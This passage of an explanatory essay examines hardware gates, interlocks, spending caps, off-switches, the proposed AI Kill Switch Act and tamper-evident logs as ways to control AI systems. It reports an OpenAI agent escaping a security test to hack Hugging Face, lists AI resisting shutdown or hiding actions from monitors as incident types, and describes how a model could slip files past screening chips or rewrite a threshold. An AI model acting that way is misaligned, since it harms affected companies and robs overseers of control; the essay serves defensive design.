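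Despite these drawbacks, a frozen model gives researchers a stable object to study. If it passes 10,000 trials this year and 10,000 similar ones next year, they can combine the results and halve the upper limit on its failure rate to 0.015%. If the developer changes the weights in between, the first trials tested a different model. This happens in practice. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the scores it published at launch.

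But researchers do not need etched silicon for this. A developer can keep an exact copy of each version, publish its hash and let researchers test it for years, and still replace it on public servers when someone finds a fault. Researchers would also need a record of the system prompt, adapters and other settings, since results for the weights alone may not describe the product people used. Permanent weights make more sense in a device with a narrow job and few kinds of input, where testers can cover most of what it will encounter and the energy savings may be worth more than the ability to update it.

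## Fixed limits outside the model and write-once logs

Permanent rules do give firm guarantees when a simple component enforces them between a model and the outside world. Nobody then has to prove anything about the model's weights. A gate, like the circuit that limited the robot arm's grip, can guarantee a rule if:

1. every action that could break the rule passes through the gate;
2. the gate can compute whether an action obeys the rule from what it observes; and
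3. the model cannot alter the gate, its settings or its sensors.

Let u be the command that the network produces, s the gate's sensor readings, and g(u, s) what the gate lets through. If g(u, s) obeys the rule for every possible u, it does so whichever network produced u. A proof of this only has to analyze g, which may be a single comparison, and can treat the network as a source of arbitrary numbers. The proof therefore still holds if the model has been poisoned or fine-tuned, or has just read an attacker's web page.

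Write-once memory helps only to keep the model from altering the gate. Engineers have to establish the other two conditions from the machine's layout and the rule itself.

### A robot arm limited to 250 millimeters per second

The current standard for industrial robot installations, ISO 10218-2:2025, requires a reduced-speed function that limits the robot to 250 millimeters per second or less, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. Guidance from the US workplace safety agency, OSHA (1987), already cited this speed as the recommended maximum while a worker programs a robot by hand.

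Consider an arm with one rotating joint, whose motor takes commands from a neural network. A sensor on the joint measures how fast it turns. The tip of the arm is r millimeters from the joint, so if the joint turns at ω radians per second, the tip moves at

v = ωr

With r = 1,000, the limit of 250 millimeters per second corresponds to 0.25 radians per second. A circuit compares the sensor's reading with a fixed threshold. If the reading is higher, the circuit cuts the motor's power and applies a brake.

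The threshold has to be below the limit, because the arm can keep accelerating until the brake takes hold. If the tip can gain at most a millimeters per second in each second, and the circuit and brake take t seconds to act, the highest possible speed is

v_max = v_threshold + a × t

For a = 2,000 and t = 0.02, the arm can gain 40 millimeters per second before the brake acts, so the threshold must be 210 or lower.

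| Speed the network commands (mm/s) | What the arm does |
|---|---|
| 100 | Moves at 100 |
| 240 | Stops after passing 210, although 240 is within the limit |
| 2,000 | Stops after passing 210, and never exceeds 250 |

This calculation doesn't use the network's weights. The arm can't use speeds between 210 and 250 if the guarantee is to hold, though a faster brake would recover part of that range.

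Small changes to the machine can break the conditions. If a worker attaches a tool 300 millimeters long, the tip is 1,300 millimeters from the joint and can reach 273 millimeters per second before the joint passes the threshold. The circuit still works, but its reading no longer determines the speed of the tip. The circuit also doesn't measure movement of the arm's base. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* describes arms mounted on mobile robots, where the motion of the wheels adds to the speed of the tip.

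The threshold also needs protection. If the robot's main computer can rewrite it, a model that can run commands on that computer may be able to raise it. Storing the threshold in one-time fuses would prevent this. But the standard lets each installation set its own limit below 250, so a factory that rearranged its equipment might have to replace the part containing the fuses.

Circuits also fail, and engineers estimate how often. By default, the reduced-speed function must meet "performance level d", which means an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, or about 114 years. This is also a probability, but engineers can calculate it from the parts' failure rates, and an attacker cannot change it with a better prompt.

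Even a slow robot arm can crush a hand against a table, so the standard also limits force and pressure for robots that work beside people. It distinguishes a trapped body part from one that the robot pushes aside. The pressure limits matter most for sharp edges. None of these limits prevents a mistake in the task itself, such as pouring the wrong chemical into a tank.

### Interlocks, missing connections and spending caps

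An interlock is a switch that prevents two conditions from occurring together. ISHN's *Friskier robots can be riskier robots* describes a car-parts factory with robots in fenced cages. When a worker opens a cage's gate, an electrical interlock turns off the power to the robots and the rotating tables. The rule depends only on whether the gate is open, which a switch can detect.

However, the interlock in that factory did not lock the power off. If someone closed the gate behind a worker, the machines might be able to start again. OSHA warns that even without power, springs, capacitors and pressurized cylinders can hold dangerous energy, and an arm can drop when a hydraulic line loses pressure. The interlock can therefore guarantee that the motors have no power while the gate is open, but not that nothing moves.

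Leaving out a connection is simpler still, because it needs no circuit to enforce the limit. A computer with no wired or wireless network hardware cannot send data over a network, whatever its software does. However, people can still carry data out on a memory stick or act on what they read on the screen.

An incident in July 2026 shows why every route to the outside world matters. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent went out of control during a security test and triggered a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. The agent must have had some route out of the test. Without one, it could have tried just as hard to attack but would not have reached anyone.

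Spending caps work well for AI agents that buy things. Suppose a company gives an agent a prepaid account containing $500. The bank approves a payment only if

amount already spent + new payment ≤ 500

The bank's computer is out of the agent's reach, and the rule only requires adding up the payments and comparing the total with the limit. The limit has to apply to the total, because a cap of $50 on each payment would still let the agent make a thousand payments. The bank also has to process payments one at a time. If the agent has spent $400 and submits two payments of $80 together, a badly designed system could check each against the same $400, approve both and let the total reach $560.

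The company can then lose at most $500 from this account, as long as the agent has no other card and nobody raises the limit at its request. The cap does not restrict what the agent buys, and $500 is enough to buy something dangerous.

### Young's case for physical bounds

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues for limits of this kind on a robot's speed, force and reach. Developers mostly try to specify what an AI should do, and Young would add hardware that restricts what it can do, much as a circuit breaker trips at a certain current regardless of the software's commands. The hardware would complement better training. Young's framework is still a concept, without a tested device.

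The argument depends on two results about the difficulty of specifying behavior. The first concerns whether a system can check its own interpretation of its instructions. In a simplified version of the problem, each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and the instructions constrain which meanings can be combined. For example, "harm" might or might not include financial loss, and one constraint might require at least one of three terms to have its broader meaning. The system must determine whether any choice of meanings satisfies every constraint.

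Three terms allow 2³ = 8 combinations, but 60 terms allow 2⁶⁰, or more than a billion billion. Young proves that the problem is NP-complete by showing that a fast method for it would also solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with no known method that is fast in every case. Young concludes that any system making such judgments quickly must rely on shortcuts, which leave some cases unverified.

That conclusion is too strong for short documents. Twenty ambiguous terms with two possible meanings each allow only about a million combinations, which a computer could check quickly. For longer documents, the result concerns only the worst case, as it does in neural network verification. A more serious problem is that a consistent interpretation may still be wrong. For example, a robot that always took "harm" to mean only broken bones would pass the check.

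Young's other result addresses this difficulty by measuring information in bits. Let O be the true answer to whether an action is harmful, and S the answer that a written specification gives. H(O) is the uncertainty about O before anyone consults the specification, and I(O; S) is how much of it the specification removes. Young's claim is that for an ambiguous concept such as harm,

I(O; S) < H(O)

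so some uncertainty always remains. For example, suppose half of all actions are harmful, which makes H(O) 1 bit, and the specification is right 90% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions. It then removes about 0.53 bits. Young proposes the ratio of the two quantities, here 0.53, as a measure of how well a developer has specified a concept.

The inequality relies on Young's assumption that the concept depends on context that no finite specification captures. This excludes simpler cases. If O is whether a heater is above 90 degrees, for example, an accurate thermometer removes all the uncertainty and the two sides are equal. The result is therefore more a precise statement of the philosophical claim than a proof of it. But it helps explain why physical bounds work, since a sensor can detect whether an arm is moving too fast, while no sensor measures harm.

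### Princeton's Asimov Box

In April 2026, Glaser and colleagues at Princeton University presented the Asimov Box, which is meant to extend outside checks from a robot's speed and force to its plans. It is a separate hardware and software platform for robots that use a language model to turn a person's request into movements. The main concern is that the person giving the orders may want the robot to do something dangerous.

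In an ordinary robot of this kind, the language model sends its commands to the motors. With the box, the commands go over a one-way link to a separate checker, which sometimes changes them before passing them to the motors. The checker's job is to enforce rules, not to please the user, and it never receives the user's request, so the user cannot talk it into an exception. Glaser and colleagues borrowed the two-sided layout from nuclear inspection equipment, for which the inspectors and the inspected country each supply a part.

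In their main example, somebody tells the robot to put a metal cube in a shipping container. The cube may be aluminum, which is harmless, or uranium. The system proceeds as follows:

1. The robot's language model writes a plan.
2. The checker assesses whether the plan is safe.
3. If the plan is safe and the checker is certain enough, the robot carries it out.
4. If the checker is uncertain, it chooses a physical test, and the robot performs it. The checker then assesses the plan again with the new information.
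5. If the plan is unsafe, or the checker cannot verify it, the system discards the plan without explanation.

A solid aluminum cube 5 centimeters on each side weighs about 340 grams, and a uranium cube of the same size weighs about 2.4 kilograms. A circuit connected to a scale could reject any cube of that size above 1 kilogram, whatever the robot's language model had written. The scale alone would also reject harmless tungsten cubes, because tungsten is about as dense as uranium, but a Geiger counter, which detects radiation, could tell the two metals apart.

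Tests take time, so the checker runs another one only if it estimates that the expected benefit exceeds the harm of the delay. The expected benefit is the probability that the result would change the checker's decision, multiplied by the importance of that change. If there is a 5% chance that weighing the cube will reveal uranium, and shipping uranium would be 1,000 times as bad as the delay from one weighing, the expected benefit is 50 times the harm of the delay. After a clear result, the chance that a second weighing would change the decision might be 0.01%. The expected benefit would then be only a tenth of the harm of the delay, so the checker would skip the second weighing.

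A measurement can show which metal the cube is made of, but the checker must also recognize that the metal matters. For a different order, the important fact might be whether a bottle contains bleach, whether a door leads to a nursery or whether the person asking owns the car. No fixed circuit can cover every such question. The checker uses learned models to interpret plans and choose tests, and those models can be wrong in the ways earlier sections described.

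One component does offer a statistical guarantee. In conformal prediction, a developer runs a model on examples with known answers and finds a score that the correct answer exceeds in, say, 90% of them. In use, the model keeps every answer above that score, and a robot using the model asks for help if too many remain. The correct answer will be among those kept about 90% of the time, but only on average and only for cases like the original examples. An adversarial user will look for unusual cases, and even in ordinary ones the method misses the correct answer about one time in ten.

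If the checker receives only the robot's planned movements and not the user's request, a false story cannot mislead it, but it also lacks true information that might show a strange order to be reasonable. Glaser and colleagues demonstrated the system on Spot, a four-legged robot, but give no error rates. Their design is still better than having one model both serve the user and check its own plans, and discarding plans that the checker cannot verify is a sensible default. The Geiger counter can guarantee a rule about radiation, but the checker is a learned system, so its judgment about harm needs testing.

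### What a screening chip could enforce

The same conditions apply to Fredenburg's proposal to route all of an AI system's output through chips with etched rules. If no output can bypass the chips and nobody can reprogram them, enforcement depends on whether they can compute the rules from the data passing through them.

| Rule | What the chip computes | Can it guarantee the rule? |
|---|---|---|
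| Send at most 1 megabyte an hour | A running total | Yes |
| Contact only these 50 addresses | A comparison with a list | Yes |
| Never send this file | A search for one sequence of bits | Only for exact copies |
| Never help a criminal | A prediction of what the recipient will do | No |

A model could get a forbidden file past the chip by compressing it, translating it or splitting it across several messages. *The Asimov Safety Architecture for Autonomous AI Agents* (Baysal, 2026), an Internet-Draft, combines a fixed list of forbidden patterns with a learned judge. Baysal concedes that such lists miss every attack that isn't on them.

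A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because the chip blocks anything not on the list. This can work for a machine with a narrow job. A chip in a chemical plant might accept only 20 commands, such as opening or closing a particular valve. If opening two valves together would be dangerous, the chip can record the position of each and refuse to open one while the other is open. Engineers can check every combination of a few valves in advance.

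A chatbot has no short list of permitted outputs. A rule strict enough to exclude every harmful paragraph would also exclude most useful ones. The chip also has no control over the reader, so a model might persuade somebody to make a payment that the chip would have stopped the model from making itself.

Fredenburg's chip could therefore enforce strict limits on how much data an AI system sends, where it sends it and how fast. These limits would be valuable, especially against theft of large files such as model weights, but they are much narrower than the replacement for Asimov's laws that Fredenburg has in mind. A learned model on the chip could judge whether the system follows broader rules, but could not guarantee that it does.

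### Off-switches

An off-switch is a gate with a simple rule that the system does not run while the switch is off. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji note in *AI Kill Switches* (2026) that refineries and chemical plants already have emergency shutdown systems, which stop a process when conditions become hazardous. In a plant, a sensor can detect excessive pressure and trigger the shutdown automatically. For an AI system, the difficult part is often deciding when to press the switch.

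An agent can also do harm before operators switch it off. If it makes 20 changes a second and operators take ten minutes to notice a problem and stop it, it will have made 12,000 changes. A rate limit makes the switch much more useful. If a gate allows one payment a minute, of up to $50, and operators always stop the agent within 30 minutes, the loss is at most about $1,500. The rate limit is easy to guarantee, but the reaction time depends on people noticing the problem.

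Designers can reduce that dependence by making the system stop unless it keeps receiving fresh permission. An attacker who cuts the connection then causes a shutdown instead of preventing one. A chip could also contain many separate checking circuits, each able to block essential operations, so that defeating one would not be enough. But a false alarm or a lost connection would stop the system too, which could be dangerous if a hospital or power grid relied on it.

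An off-switch also controls only the computers connected to it. If someone has copied the weights, shutting down the original servers does not affect the copy.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, would require the largest AI services to have off-switches. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off all users or particular ones, and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security would have to write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

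The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. The company must also offer the system through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill would probably not cover a company that only published weights for others to download. The department could update the definitions each year and would have to consider how companies make their weights available.

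Companies would have 15 days to report certain incidents. These include an AI system interfering with an order to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitor, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Another category, a "loss-of-control scenario", covers a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. After such an incident, the department could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime or face fines of up to $20 million a day.

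The bill also asks the department to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities or restoring an earlier version. These could help when a complete shutdown would disrupt essential services.

The main gap is that the definition of a reportable incident excludes events during structured tests. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, began in such a test and involved an unreleased model. A lawyer might argue that the exemption ended when the agent reached another company's servers, but the bill's text leaves this unclear.

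The bill also requires companies to have an off-switch, but not to keep it out of the model's reach. It treats a model's interference with a shutdown as an incident to report, whereas a gate that met the three conditions would prevent that interference. The department's rules could require a separate hardware switch or allow an ordinary software control. The software control might be easier to update, but it would need protection from any AI agent with access to the same computers.

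Congress has not passed the bill. In late November it was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the current Congress ended. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported plans for a separate Senate bill in September, with no timetable for a vote.

### How chained hashes protect a log

Operators need trustworthy records to know when to use an off-switch and what happened before they used it. A write-once log lets software add entries but not change or remove them. Special disks can enforce this physically. On ordinary storage, software can instead make changes detectable by joining each new entry to the previous hash and hashing the result, as a TPM does with measurements at start-up.

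With the earlier toy hash, the remainder after division by 97, a log with the entries 25, 40, 31 and 18 produces these values:

| Log | Hash after each entry |
|---|---|
| Original: 25, 40, 31, 18 | 25, 18, 85, 79 |
| Edited: 25, **41**, 31, 18 | 25, 19, 88, 88 |
| Second entry deleted: 25, 31, 18 | 25, 9, 45 |
| Last entry deleted: 25, 40, 31 | 25, 18, 85 |

An auditor who recorded the final hash, 79, can detect all three changes, but one who has only the log may miss them, because an intruder can recalculate every hash after an edit. Deleting the last entry is even easier, since the remaining hashes are already correct.

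The latest hash therefore has to be stored where the intruder cannot change it. Write-once memory suits this well because a SHA-256 hash takes only 32 bytes. Saving one every hour uses about 280 kilobytes a year, however large the log is. At that rate, the one-time memory on the OpenTitan chip would be full in about three weeks, but a write-once disk would last for many years. The operator could also send each hash to an outside organization. In either case, an intruder could still rewrite up to an hour of recent entries without causing a mismatch. Saving the hash more often shortens that period.

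A mismatch proves that something changed, but the operator needs a complete copy of the log, preferably on another machine, to restore the original. Baysal requires logs of an AI agent's actions to be kept in storage that the model cannot access or modify, and recommends sending copies elsewhere.

### Signed records of an agent's actions

The program that runs an AI agent can also sign each entry to show who made it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) describes records that include an agent's action, the person or policy that authorized it, the inputs, the tools used and the outcome. Chaining and signing the records lets an auditor detect later changes.

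The signature does not show whether the record was accurate when the program wrote it. An operator could replace the approved model or disable a filter, and the altered system could keep signing well-formed records. Sokolov compares such a log to one kept by an aircraft's crew. A flight recorder is more trustworthy because the manufacturer seals it and independent investigators open it.

Sokolov therefore adds a statement signed by the machine's hardware. When the agent acts, the program hashes the outcome with a fresh random number from the auditor. A TPM then signs this hash and its measurements of the machine, which ideally include the model's weights. The signature ties the outcome to the measured state of the machine, much as attestation can tie a chatbot's answer to proof that a filter ran.

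Sokolov tested four cases:

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Approved measurements and a fresh random number | Accepted |
| A different measurement in place of the model's | Signature valid, but the measurements do not match |
| An old statement in reply to a new random number | Rejected as out of date |
| A false outcome attached to a genuine statement | Rejected |

The mismatch in the second case is the most useful result, because the agent's own record still showed a properly authorized action. Without the hardware's record, an auditor would have had no reason to doubt the agent's record.

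The small test used a software imitation of a TPM on one workstation, an invented action record and a placeholder for the hash of a real model. It shows that the steps fit together, but not that they would withstand an attacker. Real hardware would also raise the problem of forged attestations, and Sokolov acknowledges that auditors would have to trust the manufacturer.

An auditor may not be able to reproduce the agent's output even from a genuine record, because language models usually pick word fragments partly at random. To repeat the original run, the auditor would also need the settings and the exact state of the random number generator, and the hardware would have to round its calculations in the same order. The signed record still shows which outcome the system reported at the time.

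### What logs can and cannot do

Logging an action does not stop it. If an agent deletes a customer's files and every deletion is logged, the company can find out what happened, who authorized the agent, and which files to restore from a backup. But the customer has no access to the files until they are restored, and the company may not notice the problem for weeks if nobody reads the log. A monitoring program that reads the log continuously can trigger an off-switch and prevent further deletions, but it cannot prevent the deletions it detects in the log.

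Permanent records can also change people's behavior. An employee who knows that nobody can erase the log may be less willing to disable a safeguard. Whether a log has any such effect on a model depends on the model's training.

Hashes and signatures cannot reveal an event that was never logged. If an agent makes 100 payments but its software sends only 99 to the log, those 99 entries can still form an unbroken hash chain with valid signatures. Numbering the entries doesn't expose the omission, because a payment that was never assigned a number leaves no gap in the sequence. An auditor might find the missing payment by comparing the log with the bank's independent records.

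Designers can solve part of this problem by putting the recorder inside the gate. The gate writes an entry and lets the action through only after the storage confirms it. If the storage fails, the gate blocks the action. Every action that passes the gate has an entry, but an action that takes another route still has none. The entry may also describe a command more reliably than its effect. For example, a gate can record that it sent a "close valve" command, but it needs a sensor to record whether the valve closed.

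An agent may also copy a patient's medical details or a password into the log by mistake, and nobody can then delete them from write-once storage. A company can reduce this risk by keeping sensitive records on ordinary storage and putting only a hash of each one in the permanent log. It can add random data to each record before hashing, and store that data with the record, so that nobody can guess the contents from the hash. The company can later delete the record and its random data without breaking the chain. The hash will still show that a record existed, but investigators will no longer be able to read the record.
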